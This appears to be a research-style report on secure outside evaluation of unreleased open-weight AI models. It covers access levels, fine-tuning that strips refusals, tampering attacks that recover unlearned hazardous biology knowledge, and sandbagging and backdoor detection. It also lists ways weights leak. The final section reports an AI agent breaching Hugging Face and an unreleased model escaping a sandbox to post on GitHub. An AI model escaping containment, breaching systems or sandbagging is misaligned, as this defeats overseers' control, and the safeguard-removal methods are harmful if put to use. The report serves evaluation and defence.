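# Giving outside evaluators secure access to AI model weights before release

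## Why outsiders test a model before its weights are published

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and together with a comparatively short piece of code they determine what text the model produces in response to any input. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Before doing so, a developer may ask outsiders to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A thorough test can involve running the model, examining its internal workings and retraining it. This requires some kind of access to the weights while they are still secret, and every way of giving that access carries some risk that they will leak.

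### What a copy of the weights allows

Weights are computer files that can be copied as easily as any other large file. Anyone with a copy, the matching code and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

The largest models are hard to run because they need so much computing power. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters (another word for weights). According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), running it at 16 bits per parameter takes at least 2 terabytes of memory on graphics chips, or eight Nvidia B300s or sixteen of the older H200s. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes and four B300s. Few individuals own this much hardware, but many companies and universities do, and anyone else can rent it.

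Anyone with a copy of the weights can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts to make it better at drafting them. But fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Researchers have so far had little success building protections that survive fine-tuning. Others have undone these protections with fewer than 100 training examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the evidence. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

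### Open and closed release

A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Many people call such models "open source", but the term is usually inaccurate because the developer does not release the training data and training code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with staff of the Chinese model developer Z.ai.

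With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send their requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Because every request goes through its servers, the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter the answers and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department told it that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

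After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot shut the model off, recall the copies or see what people do with them, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A company that keeps its weights closed can respond when it notices misuse, but its safeguards can fail too. Users can use prompts to make closed models misbehave, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell.

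Developers publish weights anyway because openness has large benefits. Scientists can study a model's internals, hospitals can run it on site so that patient records never leave, and speakers of languages that big companies neglect can adapt it. Tse and colleagues list these benefits, along with less dependence on a few rich firms.

### Why the tests come before release

Testing a model before its weights are published gives the developer time to act on the results. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability a week before release can train the model further, postpone the release, offer the model only through an API, or decide not to publish it. Once the weights are public, it can do little except warn people. Open release does let researchers everywhere examine the model more closely than they could any closed model, but by then the developer has lost those options.

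Z.ai used this room for manoeuvre in August 2026. The company presented its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and that it wanted to harden the model first, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Z.ai's own figures showed a rise from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4. Security partners whom Z.ai had vetted evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and the weights appeared on 28 August. (The part about the partners comes from Tse and colleagues, so in effect partly from Z.ai itself.)

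Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it was about to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Outsiders would find this claim hard to check by questioning the model. A model that does badly at hacking may have lost the skill, or it may only have learned not to use it. In the second case, someone who downloaded the weights and had suitable training data could restore the skill.

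Evaluators need to test an open-weight model both as the developer ships it and as users could modify it. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model as that attacker would. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They also trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and to complete hacking exercises.

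On one test of written biology answers, gpt-oss scored zero before this retraining because it refused to answer. Afterward, it scored above the human experts. The zero showed that the refusals worked, but not what the model could do without them. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and overall it did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its threshold for high risk. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

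SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four further tests, but OpenAI did the retraining. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than most attackers could manage, but the outside tests could measure only the capabilities that its retraining had brought out. An evaluator who wants to know whether different or more intensive retraining would reveal more has to be able to retrain the model too.

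There is little dispute that assessments of open-weight models should consider how attackers could modify them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the feasible ways a malicious party could modify the model. Tse and colleagues go further. They call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step and hold that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights. But nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate the worst case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open problem. Even a very good test therefore leaves some doubt about what a cleverer attacker could do.

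How much testing a model needs depends partly on what people can already download. If a new model can do nothing that existing open models can't, publishing it adds little risk, and Tse and colleagues would accept lighter checks for models well below the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab used similar reasoning for Inkling but did not rely on it alone. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company also considered whether the model's ease of customisation could make harmful abilities easier to use, ran a worst-case fine-tuning study, and gave four outside organisations early access. The argument for lighter checks is weak for the strongest open models, which are now close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early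 December.

### Evaluators and what they can see

An evaluator is any person or body outside the developer that tests a model. Some are academic groups, and others are private organisations. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Governments also have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

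Developers also test their own models, and usually know them best. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue for adding outsiders in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, because commercial pressure and the speed of the work can leave a developer with blind spots. Outsiders also bring different skills. When outsiders tested Inkling, Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research examined whether the model might scheme or sabotage.

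What evaluators can find depends on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the raw scores it gives each possible next word or word fragment before picking one. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of the internals and change them, for example by fine-tuning the model. A developer can provide white-box access through an interface without handing over the model's files.

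Black-box testers of a closed model see roughly what its customers will see. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access from the first day, so black-box testing can miss abilities that a downloader could bring out. Giving testers deeper access makes such misses less likely.

Deeper access also creates more ways for the weights to leak. Hurel and colleagues describe the resulting deadlock, in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack what they need for a good assessment. Their study covers only closed models, but an open-weight model is in the same position until its release, because a single company holds its weights in secret. Charnock and colleagues are less worried, since they consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely and expect that technical safeguards and practices from other industries can probably contain the risk.

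The weights need to be guarded during testing even if the developer plans to publish them a month later, because the tests are meant to find out whether it should. If the weights leak during testing, the model is out before anyone has decided that it is safe, and the developer can no longer retrain it before release, delay it or keep it behind an API. The evaluator may also have a helpful-only version, one without the training to refuse harmful requests, which the developer never meant to publish.

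### Four arrangements and an example

Developers can give outside evaluators secure access to a model's weights in four main ways. The first is to have evaluators travel to the developer's premises and test the model on its machines, where the developer controls the hardware, the room and what anyone carries out. The second is a remote fine-tuning interface, which lets evaluators work from their own offices. They send training data and commands over a network and get results back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer decides which operations to allow. The third is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory. The machine can belong to the developer, the evaluator or a cloud company, and whoever operates it should be unable to read the weights. The two sides agree beforehand on the software that will handle the weights,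 and the hardware issues a signed report of what is actually running. The fourth is to transfer a copy of the weights to a government facility, where the government controls the machines and the developer has to rely on the government's security.

Which of these is practical depends on the size of the model and the time available. The example model is a hypothetical open-weight model with one trillion parameters and a release date 30 days away. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, its weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It is about as large as Inkling and roughly a third the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

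Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days. The longest evaluations in Charnock and colleagues' scheme take more than 20, so one of them would use up the example model's entire month. Evaluators often get far less time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. Each day the evaluator and developer spend setting up secure access leaves one less day for testing or for fixing the problems the tests find.

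## What each level of access lets an evaluator find

Evaluators can run some tests of a model just by typing prompts and reading the answers. Other tests require them to retrain the model or read its internal numbers, mainly activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Gradients measure how the output would change if each weight, or each part of the prompt, changed slightly. Training algorithms use gradients to adjust the weights, and attackers can use them to search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

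The table below shows the minimum access needed for each of the main tests. It largely follows Charnock and colleagues, who took their division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They classify fine-tuning as grey-box access if evaluators only submit their own training examples, and as white-box access if evaluators also choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training and so determines what it learns.

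| Test | Least access needed | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability questions | Black-box | Skills that the model refuses to use or that training has suppressed |
| Attacks on safeguards with prompts | Black-box, though some automated attacks need probabilities or gradients | Prompts that nobody tried |
| Helpful-only testing | Black-box, with a version that does not refuse | Skills that appear only after more training |
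| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Grey-box | What other training methods would add |
| Reinforcement learning for harmful skills | White-box, or a service that lets the evaluator set the rewards | What better data or a larger budget would add |
| Reading activations | Grey-box to view some of them, white-box to view and change all of them | Behaviour whose internal signs nobody can yet recognise |
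| Attacks that use gradients | White-box | Weaknesses that the search does not reach |
| Checks for hidden behaviour | Black-box for a first look, white-box for a thorough one | Behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger |

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Drawing on that work, Charnock and colleagues write that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding some weaknesses, and that white-box methods give evaluators many more ways to look for them. Casper co-wrote both papers and two other works discussed below, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than the experiments.

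### Questions and jailbreaks

An evaluator can learn a lot about what a model can do by asking it questions. One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss used 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. Each question described a protocol containing a serious error, along with the failed result, and the model had to say how to fix the problem. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs. Their median score was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. An outsider with black-box access could have run the same test.

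A low score on a capability test is hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, refuse to use it, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can better tell these cases apart if they see the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. They count this as black-box access because the chain of thought is output rather than part of the model's internals.

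Rare behaviour takes many tries to find. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Grey-box access can reduce this number by providing the logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The evaluator can use them to calculate the probability of a particular short answer from a single run. This helps less with long answers, because a model can word the same instructions in countless ways.

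Evaluators testing a model's safeguards also can't try every possible jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst answer an evaluator gets is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could give. Automated searches do better than guessing, but some need deeper access. Of the five prompt attacks in the study, two used gradients to choose the text and a third used the probabilities the model assigns to it.

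Jailbreaks matter more for closed models than for open-weight ones, because users of closed models can do little except write prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American government institutes test several versions of the filters around their closed models, and have told them about the filters' design and known weaknesses. An evaluator with 30 days to examine an open-weight model will usually learn more from removing its refusals, as anyone who downloads the model can, than from looking for jailbreaks.

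### When a helpful-only version is enough

An evaluator can measure dangerous skills through black-box access alone with a helpful-only version of the model, but has to trust that the developer removed the refusals without damaging anything else. OpenAI checked this for gpt-oss with tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For gpt-oss, an outsider with a helpful-only version and suitable tools could probably have found most of what OpenAI's full fine-tuning revealed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. They also trained it on a range of biology data, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for it to find, but it still did worse than experts on that kind of task.

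Extra training improved hacking ability even less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player exploits a weakness in a program or system to find hidden text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error. They also tried training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of the additional methods added more than four percentage points. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints.

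One reason for this was that the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after OpenAI had trained the model to solve the exercises with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing rarely helped. OpenAI had also already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, and most of the remaining failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. A newer model without those weaknesses might gain more from specialised training. The training exercises also included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

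OpenAI could tell that fine-tuning added little only because it had tried it. An outside evaluator with just a helpful-only version would have gotten similar scores but couldn't have known how close those scores were to the model's limit.

### Skills that training has suppressed

Black-box access is much less useful when a developer has tried to remove a skill from a model altogether. Methods for doing this, known as unlearning, train the model to do badly in one subject while keeping its other abilities, so a helpful-only version would not necessarily restore the skill.

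Che and colleagues tested how well unlearning holds up. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one that other researchers had published, for 65 models in total. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six, which they call tampering attacks, changed the model's weights or its internal activations.

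The original model answered 70% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting, lowered this to 26%, close to what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it to only 28%, so an evaluator who could only write prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

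Two other methods show how much the results varied:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, even though no attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step with 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The exception was tamper attack resistance, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning and mostly did. But the model often had trouble writing fluently afterward, so few developers would want to release it.

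The results also matter for closed models. Che and colleagues compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best prompt attack on each of 65 models, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64. Against a prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that was kept secret from most of the authors, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore give evaluators a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might bring out, even when users will never be able to fine-tune the model.

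The study has limits. Every model in it was derived from the same small model, and the example model is 125 times as large. Being able to answer multiple-choice questions about biology also falls far short of being able to help someone build a weapon. In a repeat of the experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering again worked on all of them, but nine were too few to show whether tampering results reliably predict which prompts will work.

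*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common toolkit for this kind of test. It brings together attacks and defences from earlier work and measures, after each attack, whether the model complies with harmful requests and how well it still performs on general tasks. The second measurement matters because an attack that removes refusals may also damage the model, and a compliant but incompetent model is less dangerous.

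Developers have not always tested their models against tampering attacks before an open release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention them. These tests matter most when a developer says it has removed or weakened a skill, as Moonshot said of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model has a much better chance of checking such a claim than one who can only write prompts, but failing to recover the skill would not prove that nobody else could.

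### Activations and hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning works best when the evaluator knows what to look for. It is harder to use against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. An evaluator who does not know the trigger or the behaviour has no obvious examples to train on.

An evaluator with only black-box access can do a first check for hidden behaviour by varying the prompts, comparing answers and reading the chain of thought for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance. But a model with a backdoor may show nothing unusual until someone happens on the trigger. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to detect this way, even if the evaluator has the full training data and the developer's description of how the model should behave.

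An evaluator who can read a model's activations can record them while the model does two different things, such as answering honestly and lying, and train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. The probe can then flag similar activity in new conversations. Charnock and colleagues mention probes as a possible way to find sandbagging. Reading activations does not require permission to change them, so a developer could offer it as a limited service.

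White-box access also lets the evaluator change a model's activations and observe the effect. Che and colleagues included two attacks of this kind. Their success tended to correlate with that of the prompt attacks, so they helped predict which models were vulnerable to prompts. But fine-tuning was better at recovering the suppressed knowledge. An evaluator who must choose should probably ask for fine-tuning first when the concern is a dangerous skill, and for access to activations first when it is hidden behaviour.

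Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights were already public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. The methods should transfer well to an unreleased open-weight model, since it is technically the same kind of object as the models researchers have studied. It is unclear whether evaluators can use them under the security restrictions that apply before release.

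### What the reviewers of gpt-oss received

Outsiders can also find problems without access to the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) gives a similar list that also mentions transcripts of test runs, but neither list includes the weights.

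The early results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI first tried its method. OpenAI then took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It ran its standard benchmarks, gave the model longer biological design tasks, and tried by hand to provoke harmful answers.

The review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked for more checks on the test of laboratory protocols, because this was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled the test, and OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors. OpenAI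 counted nine of the recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones.

The urgent request that OpenAI only partly met was for clear criteria for when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. More access to the model would not have helped METR here, because the missing information was in the company's documents.

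METR's role was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Under its nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed a reference to the earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR could judge whether OpenAI's training method was reasonable, but it could not try a different one to see whether the model would do better.

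### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information and time. They combine the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries to the model, its earlier versions and a helpful-only version; chains of thought; the option to switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, the sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards and short statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
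| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings for tools and text generation, and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | A detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

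They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities. AL3 might be suitable when a model's abilities have jumped or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain.

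These suggestions do not fit open-weight models very well. AL1 includes no fine-tuning, so evaluators at that level could miss suppressed skills that any downloader could recover. AL2 includes fine-tuning, but the precedent that Charnock and colleagues cite is fine-tuning on a set of examples. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for success. An outsider repeating their study would need a service that supports this, which probably means some of the access in AL3. The release of a powerful open-weight model also comes close to Charnock and colleagues' description of when AL3 is appropriate, since the developer cannot reverse the release if the tests missed something.

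Deeper access has drawbacks even if nothing leaks. The developer's staff have to set it up and supervise it, and the evaluators need time to learn how to use it. Evaluators who have only a few days may get more from a helpful-only version of the model and a good set of existing tests than from activations they have no time to study. For a small update to a model that is well behind the best open ones, deeper access may not be worth the effort.

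*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, with access matched to how much confidence the audit is supposed to provide. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think this is feasible yet. Auditors would review governance records and interview staff as well as examine models, which might have answered METR's question about OpenAI's thresholds.

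### What more time makes possible

Evaluators with one to three weeks mostly have to use existing tests. Charnock and colleagues expect them to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. With more time, evaluators can write new tests for the model, build tools that help it carry out long tasks, fix broken tests and repeat noisy ones. The extra time can matter as much as deeper access. For example, a model may fail a hacking task because the evaluator's software handles its commands badly, and the evaluator needs time to notice and fix the problem.

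More time also helps evaluators avoid overstating a danger. A high score may come from a flawed test, as with the early version of OpenAI's protocol questions, or from a model that found the answers online. Wallace and colleagues had to block websites containing solutions to their hacking exercises and revise the list several times to complete it.

Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Token probabilities give steadier results from fewer runs, and Che and colleagues' tampering attacks needed less computation than the best prompt attacks. Detailed information about the developer's tests can save outsiders from repeating them. But extra time cannot make black-box access equivalent to permission to fine-tune. An evaluator could have spent months writing prompts for Che and colleagues' best unlearned models without recovering much of what one training step restored.

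For the example model, even an AL1 evaluation, at 20 business days, leaves at most two working days to fix whatever the evaluators find. The developer could start the evaluation earlier, on an unfinished version, but further training might then make the results out of date. OpenAI accepted some of this risk with gpt-oss by running its worst-case tests on a nearly final version, which it judged to have similar abilities to the one it released.

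### What the EU Code and AEF-1 require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, contains the most detailed official rules on evaluators' access. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

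The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to test their models themselves and also to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). A company can go without outside evaluators only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises these rules and lists what "adequate access" might include: activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

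The Code has a separate rule for models already on the market. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only one. They can provide this through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. Publishing an open model's weights gives evaluators the most capable version and its chains of thought, but the developer may still hold an unreleased helpful-only version. Signatories also cannot normally delay the publication of findings by more than 30 business days, a protection METR did not have when it reviewed gpt-oss.

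The Code leaves room for disagreement about how much access is appropriate before release. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, signatories must provide at least black-box access with a helpful-only version, and 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. They infer the helpful-only requirement partly from the rule for models already on the market, and they acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently.

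A stricter reading is possible, because the Future of Life Institute's summary includes gradients and full access to activations among its examples of adequate access, and Charnock and colleagues put both in AL3, beyond the state of the art. These are only examples, so a signatory could still argue that a particular test does not need them. That argument would be weak for an open-weight model, whose users will have the same access on the day of release. The Code also requires each signatory to tell the EU's AI Office what access its outside evaluators received, so regulators will at least be able to compare companies.

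The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is more general. Charnock and colleagues write that it sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving evaluators the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's earlier test results and any known weaknesses. How much access is sufficient therefore depends on what is being tested. Testing whether a model answers a list of chemistry questions might need only an API, while testing whether unlearning has worked requires fine-tuning the model.

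In AEF-1, the Forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. Users can fine-tune any open-weight model after its release, so an evaluator who can only send it prompts before then has less access than the Forum recommends.

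## How unreleased weights leak and what a leak costs

Whether deeper access is worth giving depends on how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do, given that the model may be public in a month anyway.

### Two leaks by approved recipients

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that the company said it wanted researchers to help evaluate such models. On 3 March, about a week after the first requests for access, someone posted a download link on the internet forum 4chan, and copies soon spread to other AI communities, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The leaked files reportedly contained a unique identifier meant to trace a leak to the person who had received them. Analytics India Magazine noted that several days later the download was still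 available and Meta did not seem to have acted.

In January 2024 an unfamiliar model named Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits to make the files smaller. It still matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of users' early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

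Both leaks apparently began with someone who had a legitimate copy of the files. Neither Meta's approval process nor Mistral's selection of customers prevented them. The identifier and the watermark could help the developers work out who was responsible, but not retrieve the leaked files.

The two cases show much less about the risk of a safety evaluation. Meta was running a general research programme and Mistral was serving customers, and both gave outsiders the weight files, which an evaluator can often do without. Two leaks also aren't enough to estimate a leak rate, because nobody has counted the outsiders who held unreleased weights and kept them safe. Even if 30 evaluations used full copies and none leaked, the leak rate could still be almost 10% per evaluation.

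### How weights get out

Hurel and colleagues divide the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of the developer's methods, manipulation of the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They developed the list through three online workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. Because they considered only closed models, some of the categories matter less for models whose weights will be released. Anyone will be able to jailbreak an open-weight model after its release. An evaluator could plant a backdoor in the weights, but the developer can keep it from reaching the public by giving evaluators a separate copy that it never releases.

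*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The 32 experts interviewed for the report disagreed about many of the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

An evaluator's employee could leak the weights on purpose, as an employee of one of Mistral's customers did. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the evaluator's staff, logging and reviewing their sessions, and signing contracts that require them to destroy data afterward. Contracts probably work better on organisations than on individuals. An evaluator that leaked a model would struggle to get access to another one, but an employee who wants the model to be public may not care about that. Screening will miss some of these people. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of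 employees convicted of taking data, in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in only about 40% of cases.

In a no-export environment, evaluators can run programs on the weights but cannot save files outside it. This protects against both deliberate theft and carelessness, such as a researcher copying the weights to a laptop to work over the weekend. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers and searching the network regularly for stray copies, because a thief needs only the least protected one.

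Attackers can also pose as the evaluator. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that hackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. A token is a digital key that lets one program use another without logging in each time. The hackers used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data, which they searched for more passwords and keys. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of how a trusted supplier's credentials can give attackers access to its clients' systems, although the attack did not involve model weights.

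The usual defence against stolen passwords is a second login step, preferably with a physical security key. This does less against a stolen token, because the server accepts the token in place of a new login. Tokens therefore need to expire quickly, and each should give access only to what the evaluator needs for the current test. Hurel and colleagues also suggest checking an evaluator's security before granting access and requiring the evaluator to report breaches.

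An evaluator may also finish its work and forget about an account, which an attacker can then use without anyone noticing. The remedy is to make every account expire automatically and to search for dormant ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already give auditors temporary accounts that do this. Even after the example model's release on day 30, an old account would still be dangerous if it also gave access to a helpful-only version or to the developer's training systems.

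Weights can leak without a break-in if someone sets up their storage wrongly. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that a contractor working for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone on the internet, containing guidance on which websites workers could use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues mention no evidence that anyone misused it, but the same mistake with a folder of weights could release a model. Software that scans for sensitive files in the wrong places can catch some of these errors. Keeping weights in a few central locations makes them easier to check.

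Outside hackers usually look for the weakest computer that leads to the one they want. RAND describes a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with media software on an employee's home computer, which had a flaw left unpatched for more than two years after a fix was available. Evaluators' staff also have home computers, and a small non-profit is unlikely to watch for intruders as closely as a large AI company does. Updating software promptly and hiring skilled hackers to test the system both help, but keeping the weights on a machine that runs very little other software and has few connections to anything else helps more.

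Attackers also target the companies that distribute open models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public library of open models, discovered that an attacker had used an autonomous AI agent to reach a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for its internal services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A more serious breach could expose weights that developers had uploaded privately before release.

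OpenAI then said that one of its own models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused that model.

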